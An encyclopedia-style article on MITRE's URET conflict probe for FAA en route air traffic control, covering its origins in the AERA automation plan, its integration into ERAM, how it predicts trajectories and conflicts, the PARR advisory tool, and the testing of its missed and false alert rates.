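# MITRE's URET conflict probe and the automation of en route air traffic control

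## From the AERA automation plan to URET and ERAM

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) is a conflict probe, a program that compares the predicted paths of flights and warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come closer than the required separation. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, developed it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control. Trials began in 1996, and by 2006 all 20 of the FAA's en route centers, which handle traffic between airports, had the tool. Its functions are now part of En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), the main computer system in those centers. URET began as one piece of a much larger plan called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), under which computers would have taken over most of the controllers' routine work.

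### Controlling traffic between airports

En route controllers handle aircraft between departure and approach. Each en route center divides its airspace into sectors, and a team, usually of two, works each sector. AIN's *Extra safety margin afforded by URET* compares the pair to a captain and a first officer. The radar controller, or R-side, watches the radar display, talks to pilots and works out mentally which aircraft are likely to conflict. The data controller, or D-side, looks further ahead and coordinates with neighboring sectors. Before URET, the data controller also managed the flight strips, paper slips that each summarized one aircraft's flight plan. MITRE designed URET for the data controller.

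The team's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. During URET's trials, the rule was 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 or 2,000 feet vertically, depending on altitude. When a controller's mistake let two aircraft come closer than this, the FAA recorded an operational error and investigated it. Some of these errors were minor because the controller had seen the problem and done almost enough to prevent it. In others, the controller never noticed the problem, and only luck kept the aircraft apart. The FAA used the number of errors as a measure of safety because collisions were too rare to be a useful one. *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1*, a MITRE report (Celio, Walker and McFarland, 2000), noted that in 35 years no two aircraft under US radar control had collided because of a system failure or a radar controller's mistake.

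Controllers already had one automatic warning, Conflict Alert, which projects each aircraft forward from its current speed and heading. It gives two to three minutes' notice, enough only for an urgent instruction, and takes no account of a turn or climb the aircraft is due to make. A conflict probe uses the flight plan as well as the radar track, so it can detect a conflict that will arise only after one of the aircraft turns. It also looks further ahead, which gives controllers time to resolve the conflict with a small change of route or altitude. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are 48 miles apart three minutes before they meet, but 320 miles apart and probably in different sectors twenty minutes before.

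### AERA

Engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory formed MITRE in 1958 to integrate SAGE, a computer network for US air defense. MITRE later adapted that technology for the en route computer system that the FAA put into operation in 1973. It now does its aviation work through the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development (CAASD), a federally funded research center that works for the FAA. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), Gary Nelson's memoir of working at MITRE in those years, dates CAASD's status as a separate research center to 1987, while other accounts give 1990.

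AERA predates the center. In May 1979 MITRE published a paper on how it would operate, and the FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) set out the full scheme. Much of the argument for it was about fuel. Control facilities had agreed in advance to keep certain streams of traffic at separate altitudes or on separate routes, so that nobody had to check each flight in one stream against each flight in another. Until recently, aircraft flying from La Guardia in New York to Washington had been held to 16,000 or 17,000 feet when the efficient altitude was 24,000 to 26,000, and they burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel as a result. Yet on one restricted airway in the Northeast, according to the FAA, removing the restriction would have led to a potential conflict only one percent of the time. Traffic was limited by the controllers' capacity to coordinate clearances, the permissions that tell a crew what route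 and altitude to fly, rather than by a lack of airspace. A computer that could check every flight individually would make most of the restrictions unnecessary.

Under full AERA, computers would plan traffic across several sectors at once, look 10 to 30 minutes ahead for conflicts, resolve them, send the new clearances to the aircraft and monitor whether the crews complied. The controller would become "the manager of AERA", stepping in when human judgment was needed. The FAA proposed to reach full AERA gradually, and *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) laid out six stages.

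| Package | What the computer would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predict flight paths; report conflicts with other aircraft, restricted airspace and terrain; test proposed changes | Find and issue the solution |
| AERA 1.02 | Add a longer-range check, moving weather areas and reminders of planned actions | Find and issue the solution |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggest general kinds of maneuver | Fill in the details |
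| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions | Choose one and approve its transmission |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one complete solution and send it unless stopped | Approve or veto |
| AERA 3 | Resolve routine conflicts without intervention | Handle special situations |

The sharpest change comes between AERA 2.02, which sends a clearance only if the controller acts, and AERA 2.03, which sends it unless the controller intervenes. URET corresponds closely to the first row. CAASD and the FAA initially developed it within the AERA program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

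Doubts about the later stages appear in the government's own documents from the beginning. Lipps and Swedish wrote that full automation might never be achieved, and they gave the risks to safety, training and controllers' acceptance as reasons for going in stages. The fullest contemporary critique was *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* (1982), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The office took the promised gains seriously. Domestic airlines might save about 3 percent of their fuel, then worth $250 million a year, and each en route controller might handle twice as many aircraft. Because computers do not get bored, automation might also reduce mistakes such as forgetting or failing to coordinate; controllers' mistakes caused about 60 percent of losses of separation. But the office also asked how the design would keep controllers attentive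 when they had little to do, whether software errors could go undetected, and whether controllers and airspace users would accept the system.

AERA's hardest question was what would happen when the computer failed. The FAA planned for the system to thin out traffic automatically to a level that people could manage, and to continuously store backup clearances at neighboring facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed to simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1971, in which better navigation aids had let controllers and pilots handle about 25 percent more aircraft. At the higher traffic levels, controllers had much more trouble dealing with an emergency and restoring the flow afterward. The office concluded that beyond some point the only backup for a highly automated system may be another automated system. The simulations covered landing approaches by short-takeoff aircraft,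 not cruising flight, so they could not settle the matter for AERA. They did show why the promise of doubled productivity conflicted with the promise of a human fallback, since the more traffic the automation allowed, the less able a controller would be to take it over.

MITRE also worked on the human side of AERA. Nelson describes teams of controllers who advised on each phase, and recalls "some success" in persuading them that supervising the automation would be better than directing every aircraft. Gary Klein, in *The Human Air Traffic Management Role*, a report from the AERA research program, proposed a new job of "traffic manager". He offered hypotheses about the job's tasks and listed the research still needed to examine them.

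### The cancellation of 1994

AERA needed new computers, and the FAA planned to run it on the Advanced Automation System, a replacement for the computers and displays in both en route and terminal control. The FAA gave the development contract to a team led by IBM. Under a 1985 edition of the agency's modernization plan, the first AERA software would be in operation in 1993 and the last by 2000. An interim replacement for the old en route mainframes, called Host, was in place by 1989. But the Advanced Automation System fell behind schedule, its cost rose to about $3 billion, and it was canceled in 1994. Nelson attributes the cancellation to Congress.

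Nelson, who had worked on the program's cost-benefit analysis, thinks the decision was a mistake. The analysis found that the new system would not save the FAA money, because each sector would get more screens and processors to maintain and the effect on staff costs was neutral at best. But airlines and other airspace users stood to gain far more than the system cost, even using a pessimistic 1987 cost estimate that turned out to be close to the 1994 figure. Nelson therefore considers the overrun foreseeable and the failure one of risk management. Many colleagues disagreed and blamed a "big bang" approach that tried to change too much at once. Nelson admits that the people involved never reached a consensus.

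Philippe Domogala gives a much less friendly account in *Back To The Future*, written for the international federation of controllers' associations. He presents AERA 3 as a project launched after the 1981 strike to replace the more than 11,000 controllers President Reagan had dismissed. The dates do not support this, since the FAA's concept document is from March 1981, some months before the strike, and MITRE's paper is two years older. The strike may well have made the idea more attractive to the government, however. Domogala also cites Nelson's finding that the modernization would not save public money, but omits the benefits to airspace users that Nelson set against it. His argument about staffing is stronger. If people must be able to take over when the automation fails, somebody has to employ them and keep their skills up, which removes much of the expected saving.

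None of this shows whether AERA 3 would have worked. It was abandoned along with the computers it was supposed to run on, and Nelson concedes that the supervisory role for controllers never reached a serious prototype. The only AERA function Nelson knew to be in operation by 2011 was a version of the flight plan conflict probe. Expert advice had meanwhile moved toward tools of that kind. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council panel recommended that the FAA concentrate on automation that gathers and presents information and helps controllers decide.

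### From prototype to 20 centers

A conflict probe could go into service without the Advanced Automation System because it could run alongside the existing computers. URET took flight plans and radar tracks from Host, did its own calculations and displayed the results on a separate screen, so if it stopped, controllers still had everything they had used before.

Field trials started at the Indianapolis center in January 1996, and Memphis became the second site. The first version checked for conflicts only when a controller asked it to, but MITRE soon had it checking continuously. In April 1997 the FAA decided to buy a production version, and that year controllers began using the prototype on a regular schedule. From May 1998 the two centers' URET systems exchanged data, so each could predict the paths of flights still in the other's airspace. Until June 1999 information flowed only from Host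 to URET. After that, a controller who had tested a route change in URET could send it to Host from the same workstation without retyping it.

By early 2000 both centers were running the prototype 22 hours a day, and about 800 controllers, supervisors and other staff had trained on it. MITRE had not built it to run continuously. Celio and colleagues explained that it needed the other two hours to restart and to save the previous day's data for analysis.

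URET's wider rollout began with Free Flight Phase 1, which the FAA set up in 1998, the same year government auditors reviewed URET. According to MITRE, the program was meant to put new decision aids into a limited number of facilities by the end of 2002. URET was one of five such aids and was assigned to seven of the 20 centers, including Indianapolis and Memphis. Lockheed Martin built the production version, which gave data controllers an electronic flight list that could replace the paper strips. More centers followed in a second phase, and in December 2006 AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* reported that URET was operating at all 20. This was 13 years after the date the FAA had once set for the first AERA software.

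CAASD has developed other aids for controllers. One, PARR, was meant to extend URET from finding conflicts to helping resolve them. Another, the Relative Position Indicator, helps controllers sequence aircraft approaching an airport. It projects an aircraft's path forward and displays a "ghost" target at the predicted position, so the controller can judge the order and spacing of arrivals before the streams merge.

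### Into ERAM

ERAM replaced Host, which was also aging. In 2008 the FAA's page *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* described the new system as providing all the existing functions along with new ones and a full backup. Lockheed Martin, which by then owned the business of the IBM division that had won the Advanced Automation System contract, also held the ERAM contract. The centers switched to ERAM one at a time. The work was still under way when Nelson retired from the FAA in 2011, and the last center switched in 2015.

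With the move to ERAM, URET stopped being a separate system. The conflict probe is now part of the system that processes flight plans and radar data, and is called the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST). The instructions to controllers barely changed. An older edition of the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the agency's rules for controllers, describes URET as a tool that the sector team uses for strategic planning, and tells controllers to scan it actively for predicted conflicts. The current edition uses almost the same sentences for EDST, which it calls "an integrated function of ERAM". Both list trial planning, in which the controller checks a proposed change before issuing it. The rules show continuity in what the tool does for controllers, but they do not show how much of URET's software was kept.

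The FAA is still extending ERAM but also plans to replace it. According to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, a page updated in September 2025, the system will go to Honolulu and Anchorage from 2027. In November 2025 the FAA (2025) asked for proposals for a Common Automation Platform, a single system to replace both ERAM and STARS, its counterpart for traffic around airports. The announcement does not mention the conflict probe. EDST is part of ERAM, so the new platform will have to include its own probe if controllers are to keep one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry input on common automation platform* (2025) reported that the FAA was still open to several approaches to the design.

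The Air Current reported that by April 2026 the FAA had cut the field to five companies: Collins Aerospace, Leidos, Thales, Indra and Frequentis. The transportation secretary was asking Congress for $7 billion to $10 billion for software, on top of the $12.5 billion already granted for the wider overhaul. In October, Leidos' *Air Traffic Management of the Future* (2026) still described the common platform as something the FAA was seeking.

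Under a separate contract, announced in June 2026, Air Space Intelligence is to supply the FAA with two artificial intelligence tools for managing traffic. One maps flight trajectories from airline schedules, aircraft positions and weather. The other identifies congestion or potential conflicts and offers controllers solutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026). In 1983, the FAA intended AERA 2 to do roughly the same job.

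## How URET predicts flight paths and finds conflicts

URET finds conflicts using a method from AERA. *Trajectory modeling for automated en route air traffic control (AERA)* (Brudnicki and Kirk, 1995) described software that predicted a flight's path, updated the prediction as the flight progressed and used it to detect conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Comparing two predicted paths is simple geometry, but a small error in either path can change whether a conflict is found, so most of URET's complexity comes from predicting the paths and allowing for errors.

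### Building and rebuilding a trajectory

In 2001 MITRE's engineers used FedEx 146, a flight from Memphis to Pittsburgh, as a test case. For a flight like this, URET starts with the flight plan from Host, which gives the route and the intended altitude and speed. The time at which the aircraft will pass a given point also depends on the wind and on how fast that type of aircraft climbs, so URET adds forecast winds and temperatures from the National Weather Service and performance figures for each aircraft type. It also uses a database of the local airspace, which contains the positions of fixes (the named points that define routes), the standard arrival and departure routes, and the center's altitude restrictions. From all this URET computes a trajectory, a predicted path in three dimensions and time.

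After takeoff, Host sends URET the aircraft's radar positions, and URET compares them with the trajectory. Some deviation is normal, so URET surrounds each predicted position with a conformance box, which sets how far the aircraft may stray along its path, to either side, and up or down. The box is smaller for aircraft with area navigation, equipment that lets them follow a filed route more closely. URET also adjusts the box for turns and altitude changes.

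If the radar position falls outside the box, URET rebuilds the trajectory to match the aircraft's observed behavior, including its speed and rate of climb or descent. The predicted speed is a weighted average of the planned speed, the latest tracked speed and a smoothed speed from the last several radar reports (Gaydos, Liao et al., 2013, *Analysis of Conflict Detection Performance for Trajectory-Based Descent Operations*). Averaging keeps URET from relying on an outdated plan, but it also lets a brief change of speed distort the prediction.

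### Comparing pairs of flights

URET compares trajectories two at a time. A center with 500 flights in its system has almost 125,000 possible pairs. For each conflict it finds, URET calculates the time, place and geometry of the encounter.

A simple example shows the effect of a small error. Two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on paths that cross at right angles. The second aircraft reaches the crossing point T minutes after the first. When the first is t minutes past the point, it is 8t miles beyond it, and the second still has 8(T − t) miles to go. The distance between them is 8√(t² + (T − t)²). This is smallest when t is half of T, when they are 8T/√2 miles apart, or about 5.7 miles for each minute between their arrival times.

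If two aircraft flying at 480 knots on perpendicular paths at the same altitude reach the crossing point 30 seconds apart, they pass 2.8 miles from each other, well inside the 5-mile minimum. If they reach it one minute apart, they pass 5.7 miles from each other, which is legal. A half-minute error in one arrival time can therefore turn a predicted loss of separation into a safe crossing, or the reverse. Over 20 minutes of flight, the wind forecast along an aircraft's path needs to be wrong by only 12 knots to cause an error that large.

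In *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*, Kuchar and Yang distinguish three ways of handling uncertainty about where an aircraft will fly. A system can project only the expected path, which is unreliable over long periods. It can assume that each aircraft will make the worst possible maneuver, which produces warnings about maneuvers that hardly ever happen. Or it can weigh a range of possible paths by their probability. The survey does not cover URET, which projects a single expected path, adds the conformance box as a margin for error, and estimates the probability of each conflict.

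The colors on the data controller's screen reflect that margin. Red means URET expects the two trajectories themselves to come within 5 miles of each other without vertical separation. Yellow means the trajectories stay more than 5 miles apart but the boxes around them come too close. Green means URET predicts no conflict for the next 20 minutes, and blue means the flight will pass too close to active special use airspace, such as a military training area. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), the red and yellow warnings show the number of predicted conflicts. They do not appear on the radar controller's display.

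In MITRE's test, FedEx 146 was due to cross the path of US Airways 1692, which was flying from Chicago to Charlotte. Both aircraft were level at 29,000 feet. URET predicted that they would pass 1.48 miles apart and posted a red alert almost 17 minutes before their closest approach. The test's threshold for a yellow alert was 10.5 miles. At that threshold, the two aircraft in the crossing example would qualify for a yellow alert even if they reached the crossing point 1 minute and 50 seconds apart. The margin protects against timing errors, but it also produces alerts about aircraft that would have passed each other legally.

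The size of the box is a compromise because URET uses it both as a margin for error and as the trigger for rebuilding a trajectory. A large box catches more real conflicts, but it also causes more false alerts and lets an aircraft drift further before URET corrects its trajectory. Gaydos and colleagues tested separating the two uses by adding a second check, which has smaller boxes for near predictions and larger ones for distant predictions.

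### When the alert appears, and where

When URET finds a conflict, it estimates how likely the conflict is and compares that probability with a threshold that depends on the time remaining. If the probability is above the threshold, URET displays the alert immediately, up to 20 minutes ahead. Otherwise it withholds the alert and keeps checking the pair of aircraft. The prediction improves as they get closer, until either the probability passes the threshold or the conflict disappears. URET also takes into account how often it has rebuilt the trajectories since the last clearance.

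This rule reduced nuisance alerts by about 33 percent, according to earlier MITRE studies cited in Rozen's *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)* (2001). However, it also shortens the warning for real conflicts that at first looked unlikely.

URET must also choose which sector to notify. AIN reported that the alert goes to the sector where the aircraft are flying at the time, to give controllers the longest possible notice. Sectors lie above one another as well as side by side, so URET needs the right altitude to choose correctly. The FAA warns controllers that URET may alert the wrong sector if they do not enter interim altitudes, the temporary levels they give to aircraft climbing or descending in steps. When MITRE investigated controllers' reports of missed alerts, Celio and colleagues found that in most cases URET had detected the conflict but had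 notified a different sector from the one the controller expected, or had displayed the alert later than expected.

URET does not look for conflicts in certain areas that centers define near busy airports. Controllers there turn and slow aircraft from minute to minute, so a prediction based on the flight plan is of little use. Centers can also filter out alerts between two aircraft in the same stream of arrivals, and Gaydos and colleagues note that most busy arrival and departure sectors did so. A controller can stop the probe for a single aircraft too, but FAA rules normally require the controller to restart it before handing the flight to another sector.

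### Where prediction fails

URET does not receive what controllers say to pilots. If a controller tells a crew to turn 20 degrees left without entering the change in the computer, URET still has the old route. It will rebuild the trajectory once the aircraft leaves its box, but it has no information about when the aircraft will turn back. Controllers often use such headings, called vectors, to delay aircraft on their way to a busy airport. FAA rules require controllers to enter changes promptly and warn that old data can mislead neighboring sectors and centers as well as their own.

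A new clearance can also create a conflict. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan's *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe* calls conflicts that arise without enough notice "pop-ups", including those that begin soon after a clearance or soon after an aircraft leaves an area where detection is off. No probe can predict what a controller will decide next, so the FAA's testers excused late alerts in these cases.

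Climbs and descents are harder to predict than level flight. At one extreme, according to Paglione and colleagues, a probe can easily detect a head-on collision between two cruising aircraft. At the other, it has much more trouble when one aircraft is climbing, the other is descending in nearly the same direction, and they will pass just inside the minimum separation.

Much of the uncertainty in predicting a descent is about where it begins. A controller may clear a crew to descend when the aircraft's own flight computer recommends it, but the flight plan in Host or ERAM cannot record that clearance. The software predicts an immediate descent if the controller enters the lower altitude, and otherwise estimates the starting point from the altitude the aircraft must reach later. Gaydos and colleagues simulated arrivals at Denver in which aircraft descended with their engines near idle, and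 found that about 85 percent of the false alerts concerned conflicts after the predicted start of descent. Withholding unlikely alerts for longer did not remove any of them. The simulation left out errors in the wind forecast and differences in aircraft weight, so it isolated the weakness in the descent model. It also included more near-idle descents than controllers handled at the time, so the problem was probably smaller in daily use.

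If an aircraft is circling in a hold and nobody has entered a holding clearance, URET's predicted trajectory continues toward the destination. Rozen lists this as a known limitation of URET's design, along with flights on military training routes. Errors in the airspace database can also make predictions wrong. In some of the cases Rozen describes, the database placed a fix hundreds of miles from the actual route, so an aircraft could follow its clearance exactly and still be far from its predicted position.

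Because of such errors, the FAA does not let controllers use URET's predicted positions to separate aircraft. They must use radar positions and the altitude that each aircraft reports.

### Trial plans

Trial plans use the same prediction software. If the crew of FedEx 146 asks for a higher altitude to avoid turbulence, the data controller enters the new altitude as a trial plan. URET builds a second trajectory alongside the current one, checks it against the other flights and color-codes the result. If the controller accepts the change, URET supplies the wording of the clearance and can send the amendment to Host. The controller can also send the trial plan to another sector for agreement without calling.

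Under FAA rules, controllers should use trial plans, when they have time, to test conflict solutions, pilot requests and the removal of routine restrictions. When a pilot's request produces no alerts, controllers should make every effort to grant it unless it would cause trouble for another sector. A green (no-alert) result still depends on the accuracy of the predicted trajectories and covers only the next 20 minutes.

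### PARR

With trial plans, the controller has to think of the solution. MITRE designed Problem Analysis, Resolution and Ranking (PARR) to propose solutions. PARR would have brought URET close to AERA 2.02, in which the controller chose among the computer's solutions.

The simpler of PARR's two parts improved URET's menus. When a controller opened the altitude menu, for example, PARR tested a range of altitudes at once and colored each entry by its result. *Enhanced Trial Planning and Problem Resolution Tools to Support Free Flight Operations* (Kirk, 2000) traces this idea to AERA's "Quick Trial Planning".

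The second part searched for ways to resolve a conflict. By 2001 it could offer up to nine solutions for each aircraft:

- a direct route to a later fix
- a detour through a fix to the left or right of the route
- removal of an altitude restriction
- a level above or below the conflict
- a vector to the left or right
- a change of speed

Each PARR solution moved only one aircraft and later returned it to its route or destination. PARR looked for solutions that would clear all of that aircraft's conflicts within 20 minutes without causing new ones. According to Kirk, it ranked the results by factors such as the seriousness of any remaining conflict, the effect on arrival time and the size of the altitude change.

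MITRE tested the search on four hours of traffic recorded at Indianapolis on April 29, 2001. PARR found at least one conflict-free solution in 93.0 percent of cases three minutes before the conflict, 94.4 percent at six minutes and 94.1 percent at twelve. MITRE then compared PARR with a slower program that tried every option within set limits. PARR found 39 of the 41 conflict-free direct routes and 871 of the 877 altitude changes, so its shortcuts missed few solutions, at least for these two types of maneuver. "Conflict-free" in these tests meant that URET predicted no conflict, so any error in URET's trajectories would have affected both programs equally.

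The FedEx test partly checked whether the solutions would work in flight. PARR's highest-ranked turn for FedEx 146 was about ten degrees to the left, which would take it behind the US Airways flight. MITRE simulated the turn 20 times, allowing 25 seconds for the controller to give the instruction and an average of 30 seconds, with random variation, for the pilot to respond. The aircraft passed between 10.6 and 12.8 miles apart. When the US Airways flight turned instead, the distances were 10.13 to 11.06 miles, and in three of the 20 runs they fell below the threshold for a new yellow alert. All these distances are more than twice the legal minimum, so the solutions were safe in the simulation, but the detours were larger than they would have been with perfect prediction.

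Another test compared PARR with what controllers had done. MITRE transcribed four hours of radio instructions from an Indianapolis sector that was not using URET, and selected 70 predicted conflicts in which a controller had given one of the aircraft a clearance. About two-thirds of these clearances came less than three minutes before the predicted conflict. At the moment the controller acted, PARR had a conflict-free solution in 67 percent of cases, far fewer than in the other recording. The difference suggests that PARR's success depended heavily on the traffic and on which conflicts MITRE chose. The typical sideways maneuver delayed the aircraft by 46 seconds if PARR calculated it when the controller acted, but by 27 seconds if it did so five minutes earlier.

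In May 2001, six Indianapolis controllers tried PARR for two days, first on recorded traffic and then in a training laboratory with a live traffic feed. They considered many of the solutions good enough to issue unchanged, especially direct routes to a later fix, and found some that controllers might overlook out of habit. They thought solutions with several steps were more useful as suggestions than as clearances. The feedback was encouraging, but it consisted of six people's opinions, given to PARR's developers. The evaluation did not measure whether the controllers resolved conflicts better with PARR.

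PARR appears never to have gone into service. Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically* (2003), an article by two of its developers, said that research on the colored menus was complete and deployment was "currently being planned". Ten years later, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) described controllers as using a conflict probe and trial planning. The FAA was still planning menus with built-in conflict checks for the radar controller's position.

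Hah and colleagues tested a newer tool with a similar purpose in a simulation with twelve controllers. The tool proposed a solution as soon as a controller began to enter a clearance that might cause a conflict. The controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly and mostly liked the tool, but it did not change their workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew.

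## How accuracy and safety were tested

The tests of PARR mostly treated URET's predictions as correct, but those predictions are difficult to check against real traffic. Controllers keep aircraft apart, so a recording of an ordinary day contains almost no losses of separation to test a probe against. If a controller turns an aircraft after an alert, nobody can tell from the recording whether the alert was right. MITRE therefore measured URET's prediction errors and calculated how often errors of that size would lead to a wrong alert. The FAA's William J. Hughes Technical Center, a research and test site near Atlantic City, altered recorded traffic so that it contained conflicts.

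### MITRE's estimate of missed and false alerts

For each new version of URET, MITRE's engineers ran the software on recorded flight plans, radar tracks and weather forecasts. According to Rozen, they compared each radar position with the position URET had predicted minutes earlier, and measured how far the aircraft was ahead or behind, to the left or right, and above or below. For the horizontal errors, they fitted smooth curves giving the typical error for predictions one minute ahead, two minutes ahead and so on. They fitted separate curves for aircraft with area navigation.

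The engineers then applied the curves to imaginary pairs of aircraft, both flying at 480 knots. For each pair they fixed the distance at which the two would actually pass, the angle between their paths and the time left until they were closest. Around each aircraft they drew a box extending three standard deviations in every horizontal direction, divided it into small cells, and gave each cell a probability. For every combination of a cell from one box and a cell from the other, a program calculated how close the aircraft would pass if they were in those two cells. It then added up the probabilities of all the combinations close enough to cause an alert:

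P(alert) = Σ pᵢqⱼ, summed over all cells i and j for which dᵢⱼ < h

Here pᵢ is the probability that the first aircraft is in cell i, qⱼ is the probability that the second is in cell j, dᵢⱼ is the distance at which they would then pass, and h is the distance that triggers an alert. The value of h is 5 miles for a red alert and larger for a yellow alert, where it depends on the angle and the size of the conformance boxes. MITRE averaged the results over six angles and over the mix of navigation equipment in the traffic.

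Rozen reports results for two five-hour samples, from August 5, 1999 and February 8, 2000, each with more than 5,000 flights. A pair of aircraft that passed just over 5 miles apart, which is legal, had about a 50 percent chance of causing an alert. At 15 miles the chance was about 1 percent. The high rate near the limit is hard to avoid because a small prediction error is about as likely to make such a pair look too close as to make it look safe. A probe that reliably caught pairs passing at 4.9 miles would also have to flag many that passed at 5.1 miles.

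MITRE counted an alert as missed if URET had not predicted the conflict by a set time before the closest approach. It used two thresholds, five minutes and one minute.

| Actual distance at closest approach | Missed at five minutes (1999 / 2000 sample) | Missed at one minute (1999 / 2000 sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 0.39% / 0.56% | 0.013% / 0.030% |
| 3 miles | 1.7% / 2.2% | 0.21% / 0.32% |
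| 5 miles | 5.6% / 6.6% | 1.4% / 1.9% |

The probe therefore performed best where a mistake would be most dangerous. For two aircraft on course to collide, it would fail to give five minutes' notice in about one in 180 to 250 cases. Red alerts came on average about 10 minutes before the predicted conflict, and alerts of all kinds about 9 minutes before, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 minutes.

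A pair of aircraft passing at just over 5 miles has only an even chance of an alert, while a pair at exactly 5 miles has a 94 percent chance, mostly because MITRE counted alerts differently in the two cases. Its false alert rate covered only red alerts, but its missed alert rate also counted yellow alerts as detections. Both choices favor URET, because a controller who saw both colors would get more false alerts than the false alert rate suggests, and one who ignored yellow alerts would miss more conflicts than the table suggests.

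The calculation has other limits. MITRE removed flights with very large errors, such as more than 50 miles horizontally, if it could trace them to a known cause, such as a hold or a software fault awaiting repair. URET still processes such flights in service, so the published rates describe its performance when nothing unusual has gone wrong. The rates also exclude vertical error, although prediction is weakest in climbs and descents. MITRE measured that error separately, as the chance that a climbing or descending aircraft would be within 500 or 1,500 feet of its predicted altitude. Rozen thought a combined measure would be useful but complex. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the two aircraft's errors are independent, which is doubtful when both are flying through the same badly forecast wind.

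Rozen set no pass mark. MITRE compared each version with the one before and relied on controllers' evaluations to decide whether the tool was acceptable.

### The 1998 audit

MITRE was measuring its own product, which the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal programs, had already raised as a problem. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998) found that the numerical evidence on URET came from only two centers and that nobody had independently validated it. The Technical Center began its own validation only in October 1997, six months after the FAA had decided to buy a production version, and had not finished when the auditors completed their work in January 1998.

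The Technical Center had reviewed URET's algorithms and found their assumptions reasonable for a prototype, but it wanted someone independent to verify them. The FAA team responsible for the production version agreed that the shortage of data was a technical risk. To reduce that risk, it drafted the new system's performance requirements from URET's existing results. This gave the contractor a definite target, but it meant the production version had to perform like the prototype, whether or not the prototype was good enough. GAO also found no clear industry or government standard for evaluating such a prototype, and did not itself check the performance data.

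In August 2001 GAO warned that the FAA's schedule might not leave time to collect enough data to decide whether to send URET to more centers.

### Making conflicts from recorded traffic

The Technical Center published a report on URET's conflict predictions in April 1998 and another on its trajectories in May 1999. It also developed a method for testing any conflict probe, which Paglione and colleagues describe. The testers take several hours of recorded traffic, typically 1,500 to 3,000 flights, and shift individual flights in time until more than 100 pairs conflict. Each aircraft still follows its recorded path, including any deviations from its flight plan, but two that were never near each other may now meet. Since no controller reacts to the alerts, the testers can see which conflicts happen.

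The testers counted an alert as valid only if it appeared early enough, normally five minutes before the conflict for URET, and was still displayed when the conflict started. In one example over Memphis, a flight descending from 35,000 feet to 31,000 crossed the path of another already at 31,000, and they came within 4.8 miles and 1,050 feet of each other. The probe raised four alerts. The first lasted four seconds and the second two and a half minutes, and both counted as false because the probe withdrew them long before the conflict. The testers discarded the third, which the probe had withdrawn after a new clearance. The fourth appeared only two minutes and five seconds before the conflict, but the testers accepted it as valid because the descent clearance had arrived at that same moment.

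The Technical Center mainly used the method for regression testing, which checks that a software change has not made a program worse. Paglione and colleagues demonstrated it on two hours of Indianapolis traffic from May 26, 1999, containing 211 conflicts and 1,715 pairs of aircraft that came fairly close without conflicting. They ran an FAA laboratory prototype twice, adding a 60-knot error to the wind forecast the second time.

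| | Normal forecast | Forecast with 60-knot error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 174 | 168 |
| Missed alerts | 37 | 43 |
| False alerts | 449 | 522 |

Both runs used the same traffic, so the testers compared only the cases where the results differed. If b is the number of cases that only the first run got right and c is the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). For missed alerts, b was 12 and c was 6, which gives 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. For false alerts, the numbers were 167 and 94, which gives 20.4, far too large to attribute to chance. The bad forecast therefore increased false alerts. Its effect on missed alerts remains uncertain, because 18 differing cases are too few to rule one out.

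Even with the normal forecast, the prototype missed 18 percent of the conflicts, much more than MITRE reported for URET. The two results are not directly comparable because the Technical Center tested a different program, included vertical errors, and counted late warnings as missed unless there was an accepted reason for the delay.

### The reliability of the ERAM probe

By 2012 the FAA was considering whether to put the probe's alerts on the radar controller's display, where false alerts could seriously distract the controller. Rein and colleagues tried to establish how accurate an automated aid must be to improve people's performance, and whether the ERAM probe was that accurate.

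For the first question, Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments in which people did a task, such as flying, driving or screening baggage, with and without an imperfect aid. They measured the benefit of each aid as d, the change in performance divided by its standard deviation, and plotted it against R, the proportion of cases the aid got right. The best-fitting line was d = 7.11R − 4.64, which crosses zero at R = 0.65. An aid that was right less than 65 percent of the time would therefore tend to make performance worse.

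The threshold is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. Only one of the experiments concerned air traffic control, and many used people with no expertise in the task, who may have gained more from an imperfect aid than an experienced controller would. Only two experiments, both by the same research group, found that an aid made performance worse, and without them no threshold could have been estimated.

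Whether the probe passed depended on how Rein and colleagues counted the pairs of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert. Suppose a test includes 1,000 pairs, of which 10 conflict, and the probe catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 20 harmless pairs. It is right about 979 pairs, or 97.9 percent, but only 9 of its 29 alerts, or 31 percent, are valid. If the tester leaves out the 970 pairs that correctly received no alert, the probe's score falls to 9 out of 30, or 30 percent. If those pairs are counted, a useless program that never gave an alert would score 99 percent.

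The first score also depends on which harmless aircraft pairs the tester includes. If the tester drops 800 pairs that never came near each other, the score falls from 97.9 to 89.5 percent, even though the probe's alerts are the same.

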